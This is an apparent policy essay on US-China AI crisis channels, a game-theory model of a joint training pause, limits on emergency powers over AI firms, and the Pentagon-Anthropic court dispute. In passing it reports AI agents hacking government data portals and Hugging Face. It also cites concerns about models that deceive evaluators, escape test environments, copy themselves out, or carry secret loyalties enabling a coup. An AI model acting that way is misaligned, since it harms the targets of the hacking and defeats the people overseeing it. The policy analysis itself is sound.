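Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House, which calls the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same commitments but calls it AI. Neither leader offered to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi said the two countries had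 a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

In November Bessent said the aims included preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. The Chinese account was more cautious. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Volný's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Even Bessent's version extended an earlier promise, since Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

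The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Military contacts have also grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes an early November meeting on crisis communications and slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

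An incident channel could be useful in a case like the summer's. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, among other sites. If they had hacked a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have needed to know quickly that this was a failed test and not an American attack. But the American and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

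China has also left a crisis line unanswered. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023 the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone link meant for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel also cites a 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, which failed because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. He recommends starting with one or two narrow working groups. This is less ambitious than a treaty to pause AI, but it fits what happened after Chernobyl, when countries agreed on warnings much more easily than on what to build.

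### A two-country game

A simple game helps explain when a crisis might lead to more than warnings. Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause or continue frontier training, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| A country's choice | If the other pauses | If the other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, before a crisis | 4 | 1 |
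| Continue, after a crisis | 2 | 1 |

Two countries that both pause are safer than two that both continue. A country that pauses alone falls behind and still faces the danger from the other country's models. Before a crisis, a country that continues alone does best, because it gains a lead.

Let *p* be the probability that the other country pauses. Before the crisis, pausing is worth 3*p* on average, and continuing is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Continuing is therefore worth 1 more than pausing, however likely the other country is to pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

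Now suppose that a disaster convinces both governments that racing ahead alone is dangerous even for the winner, and the payoff for doing so falls from 4 to 2. Continuing is then worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 50 per cent. If a government thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to pause, pausing is worth 1.8 and continuing 1.6. At 40 per cent, pausing is worth 1.2 and continuing 1.4.

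A more frightening crisis lowers the threshold. If the payoff for continuing alone fell only to 2.5, a government would need to be 67 per cent confident that the other would pause. If it fell to 1, 33 per cent would be enough. A crisis can therefore make a joint pause possible in this game, but both countries might still continue if each expected the other to.

Verification raises *p*, since a country is less likely to cheat if it expects inspectors to notice. It also reduces the harm from being cheated, since a government that can detect within days that the other is still training can restart before it has lost much. If this raised the payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 0.8, the threshold would fall from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, so a government could take the risk even if it thought the other would probably cheat.

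China's refusal to let outsiders examine model weights is less of an obstacle to a short pause than to a permanent safety regime, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off without seeing any weights. A permanent regime would need closer access, and neither Chinese nor American rules give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory during training. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that Amodei has proposed such access in the United States, while Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms themselves.

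Blame lowers *p*. If an American model caused the disaster, Chinese officials might conclude that American companies were careless and that their own laboratories were safe. China's payoff for continuing alone would stay at 4, and it would never do better by pausing. American officials might be badly frightened, with a payoff of 2 for continuing alone, but they would expect China to continue and so would have no reason to pause either. For both countries to pause, each has to believe that the danger applies to it and that the other country believes the same about itself.

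China and the United States have some common ground. The Indian Express reports that a Chinese national standards committee now lists models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves among the risks of frontier AI. American developers worry about these dangers too. Chatham House recommends joint investigations, so that countries can agree on a cause and announce it together. It cites Britain and the EU, which jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. Allies can agree to blame a rival fairly easily, but an American and Chinese team would have to investigate one of its own members.

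The game does not account for China being behind the United States. A joint pause would preserve the American lead, so China might value it at less than 3. If China valued it at less than 2, continuing would be its better choice whatever the United States did, even after the crisis. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating limits while behind.

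The United States, however, could pause first for 30 days and lose only a small part of its lead, which is far from the worst payoff in the table. It could open the idle data centres to some form of checking, ask China to pause too, and then decide whether to extend its own pause. China might still refuse, but its officials could base their estimate of *p* on something they had seen instead of on a promise.

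## What keeps emergency powers from being abused or made permanent?

A government that halts AI development for 30 days can renew the order repeatedly. Governments have often kept powers they first described as temporary. With frontier AI, they would have an extra reason to do so, because the models under their control would be useful to them.

### Why temporary powers last

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known explanation of why emergency powers persist in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his account, the US government grew during both world wars and the Depression. Though it shrank after the wars, it never returned to the size it would have had without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. Agencies set up for an emergency acquired staff and beneficiaries who defended them, and the public got used to controls it would once have rejected.

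Nobody can measure how large the government would otherwise have become, so the argument is hard to test. It also fits some powers better than others. The ban on flying after September 11, 2001 ended within days, partly because airlines and passengers wanted it lifted. A ban on a popular AI model would face similar opposition. The ratchet is a bigger danger with powers that few people notice, such as a right to read developers' activity logs or to use their unreleased models.

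The Patriot Act fits this pattern. Congress passed it within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, including section 215, which let investigators demand business records. Officials were using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

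The expiry dates still helped. A deadline in 2015 forced a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 Congress and the president could not agree on another renewal, so section 215 lapsed, except for investigations already under way. The expiry dates did little while most voters and many legislators did not know how officials were using the power, and worked much better once they did.

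American national emergencies have weaker limits. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. The Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made that procedure unusable. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

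### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *When Democracy has a Fever* and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The final article, *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), put the figure at 75 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 4 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would make it 7 in 100.

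The estimate does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A war or an attempted coup can lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy in other ways. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a pretext. Lührmann and Rooney compare states of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. The estimate also changed from 59 to 75 per cent between versions, which is another reason not to rely on the exact number.

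The study is also only a rough guide to an order against one AI company, because in many countries a state of emergency lets the government suspend everyone's rights. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney judged that the border emergency carried real risks, although American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's.

A government can also act without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's president, acting on the government's initiative, issued so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The US government did not need a declared emergency for its June 2026 export order against Anthropic, so a law that limited only declarations would not have applied to it.

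### What a government could gain from AI

Ordering a company to hand over a model, unlike ordering it to switch the model off, gives officials a tool they can use afterwards for surveillance, hacking, military planning and propaganda.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build a police force and army of totally loyal drones and robots. It also considers a "self-coup", in which people already in office use automated forces to stay there. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but a small group with highly advanced AI might need hardly anyone else. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that presidential power has grown before, but always within human limits that AI could remove.

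Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also warn of secret loyalties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their concern that someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the law while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. An entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems. If officials took over a laboratory in an emergency and retrained its models in secret, few outsiders could notice.

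No government is known to have tried this, and the worst scenarios assume armies and agencies that run largely on AI. But a government that could not stop a powerful AI company would be vulnerable to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* is mainly about companies, which could acquire intelligence tools and cyberweapons comparable to a state's without any democratic checks.

This is a good argument for giving governments the power to stop a model but not to use it. An order that halted a model for everyone except the Pentagon would leave the Pentagon as its only user, so a halt should normally cover the government's own use, with narrow exceptions for defending against the attack in progress. If someone has to lock up the model's weights, the developer, a court and an agency could each hold part of the key, so that none of them could run the model alone.

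### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, US officials and a developer disputed who decides how the government uses a frontier model. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how officials treat a developer that refuses them, although it did not arise from an AI disaster.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

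In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI and that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

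On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

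The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and allowed up to six months for the change. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

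Hegseth made the formal designations in early March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 statute on the military's sensitive systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
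| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was a contract dispute |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

### The security argument and the retaliation claim

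The government's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. He warned that AI models are opaque and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He later added that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits, which would work poorly in combat.

The appeals court accepted a narrower version of this argument. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some requests from government users. Thayer (2026) likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier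 creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found the broader fear baseless. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The refusals involved a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model trained to refuse certain tasks is still a problem for an army, but the army can solve it by buying another model, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do.

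She based her finding of retaliation largely on the government's own words. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

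The appeals court's majority answered that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused an essential term, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. That plausibly explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using it too, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

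The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the statutes are worded differently and the appeals court was not reviewing the government-wide ban. In September the government told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts do disagree about motive, since Hegseth signed both designation letters on the same day. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

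If the September ruling stands, the government will have broad power over American developers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. National Law Review adds that the same reasoning could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

The case also suggests that courts would readily accept claims of urgency in an AI emergency, and so provide little protection in its first weeks. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI during a war. Hegseth had cited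 an urgent need to act, yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the software.

Officials are meanwhile using supply-chain powers more often. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign that these powers are becoming an important tool. As a foreign company, DeepSeek is much closer to the kind of target Congress had in mind.

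### Limits to write before a crisis

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in October 2026, proposes limits on governors' emergency powers over AI:

- A governor should need objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
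- It should expire after a fixed term, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
- The law should list the powers available in an AI incident and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

Frazier wants states to do this now because they limited governors' powers over COVID-19 only after governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In addition to Pennsylvania's 21-day limit, Kentucky limited many emergency orders to 30 days and Ohio limited emergencies to 90 days, unless legislators extend them. Frazier calls these late reforms unnecessarily partisan, which is fair in some states, but Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto.

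Each limit has a drawback. An objective trigger can miss a danger that nobody foresaw. If the law required damage to the power grid, for example, officials could not act against a model that they had caught copying itself to outside computers. Experts would need security clearances, computing power and access to unreleased models, all of which take time and money to arrange. They should also be independent of the officials who want the order. In June 2026, by Anthropic's account, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards on a model that the Commerce Department had forced offline.

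A narrow list of powers could leave officials unable to act against a company that refused to obey. Commandeering a data centre is drastic, but it may be the only way to stop a model if the owner will not cooperate or has lost control of the building's systems. Legislators could allow it only with a judge's approval.

### Rising majorities

Legislative approval is a weak check when the leader's party controls the legislature. Turkey declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in July 2016, and its parliament extended it seven times, for three months at a time. During the emergency, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that greatly expanded the president's powers.

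In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive act alone for a week or two, then requiring a larger legislative majority for each renewal. The table applies his scheme to the US House of Representatives, counting all 435 members.

| Period | Share needed | House votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two months | A majority | 218 |
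| Two months after that | 60% | 261 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 305 |
| Each later period of two months | 80% | 348 |

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party and its nationalist allies had won about 65 per cent of the seats in Turkey's parliament, enough to meet the 60 per cent threshold but not the 70 per cent one. Under Ackerman's rule, the emergency would therefore have ended within about five months unless other parties had supported it.

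Ackerman's rule reverses the American one, under which opponents need two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. The weakness of Ackerman's rule is that after about six months, 88 members of the House could end a halt that everyone else considered necessary. AI companies would need to persuade only that many members, and they have plenty of money for lobbying.

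### Courts and compensation

A court can check whether officials had evidence and used the right law, but judges need time and usually defer on national security. Lin's ruling suggests a workable rule for when officials may act without warning. She accepted that the government can freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets before notifying it, because the group might otherwise move the money. The equivalent risk in AI would be that a company or an intruder could copy the weights elsewhere. Without that risk, the government should give its reasons before acting, and in either case the company should get a hearing within days. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an appeal but sets no deadline for the court.

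Compensation would make officials weigh the cost of an order, and companies that expected it might be quicker to report a danger. It could also be very expensive, since a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $4.1 billion in 30 days. Paying for lost profits rather than lost revenue would cost less. A developer whose carelessness caused the emergency should probably get nothing. The strongest claim to compensation belongs to companies that had done nothing wrong but had to stop while investigators looked for the source.

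### Speed, and dangers that outlast an order

Critics argue that such checks would slow the response. Frazier answers that his reforms would still let a governor act in the first hours of a real crisis. This is true of legislative votes and expiry dates, which come later, but requiring independent findings before officials can act could cause a serious delay. In July 2026, for example, the public did not learn for twelve days whose models had attacked Hugging Face.

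The law should require more evidence the longer an emergency order lasts. An official could issue a first order on reasonable suspicion, lasting perhaps three days and limited to stopping activity and preserving records. Extending it to two weeks would require a finding from the independent experts, and anything longer would require a vote. This would limit the damage from a mistaken order. If the law also counted nearly identical orders towards the same time limit, officials could not avoid these checks by issuing a new order on the fourth day.

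The opposite worry is that a short order may expire while the model is still dangerous. A model that can design a pathogen will be just as capable after 30 days, and legislators may have lost interest by then. Longer-lasting emergency powers are a poor solution, because officials could use them against every developer to contain one model.

Legislators could set a short limit on any general halt to AI development and allow a separate, longer restriction on a named model. That restriction would last until the developer passed a published safety test, and a court could review it at regular intervals. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed a similar restriction in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. It used its standing safety powers, and other aircraft kept flying. Boeing knew that it had to fix the flight-control software and satisfy the regulator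 before the ban would end. However, regulators had decades of experience in certifying aircraft, and nobody has yet written a comparable test for a frontier model.
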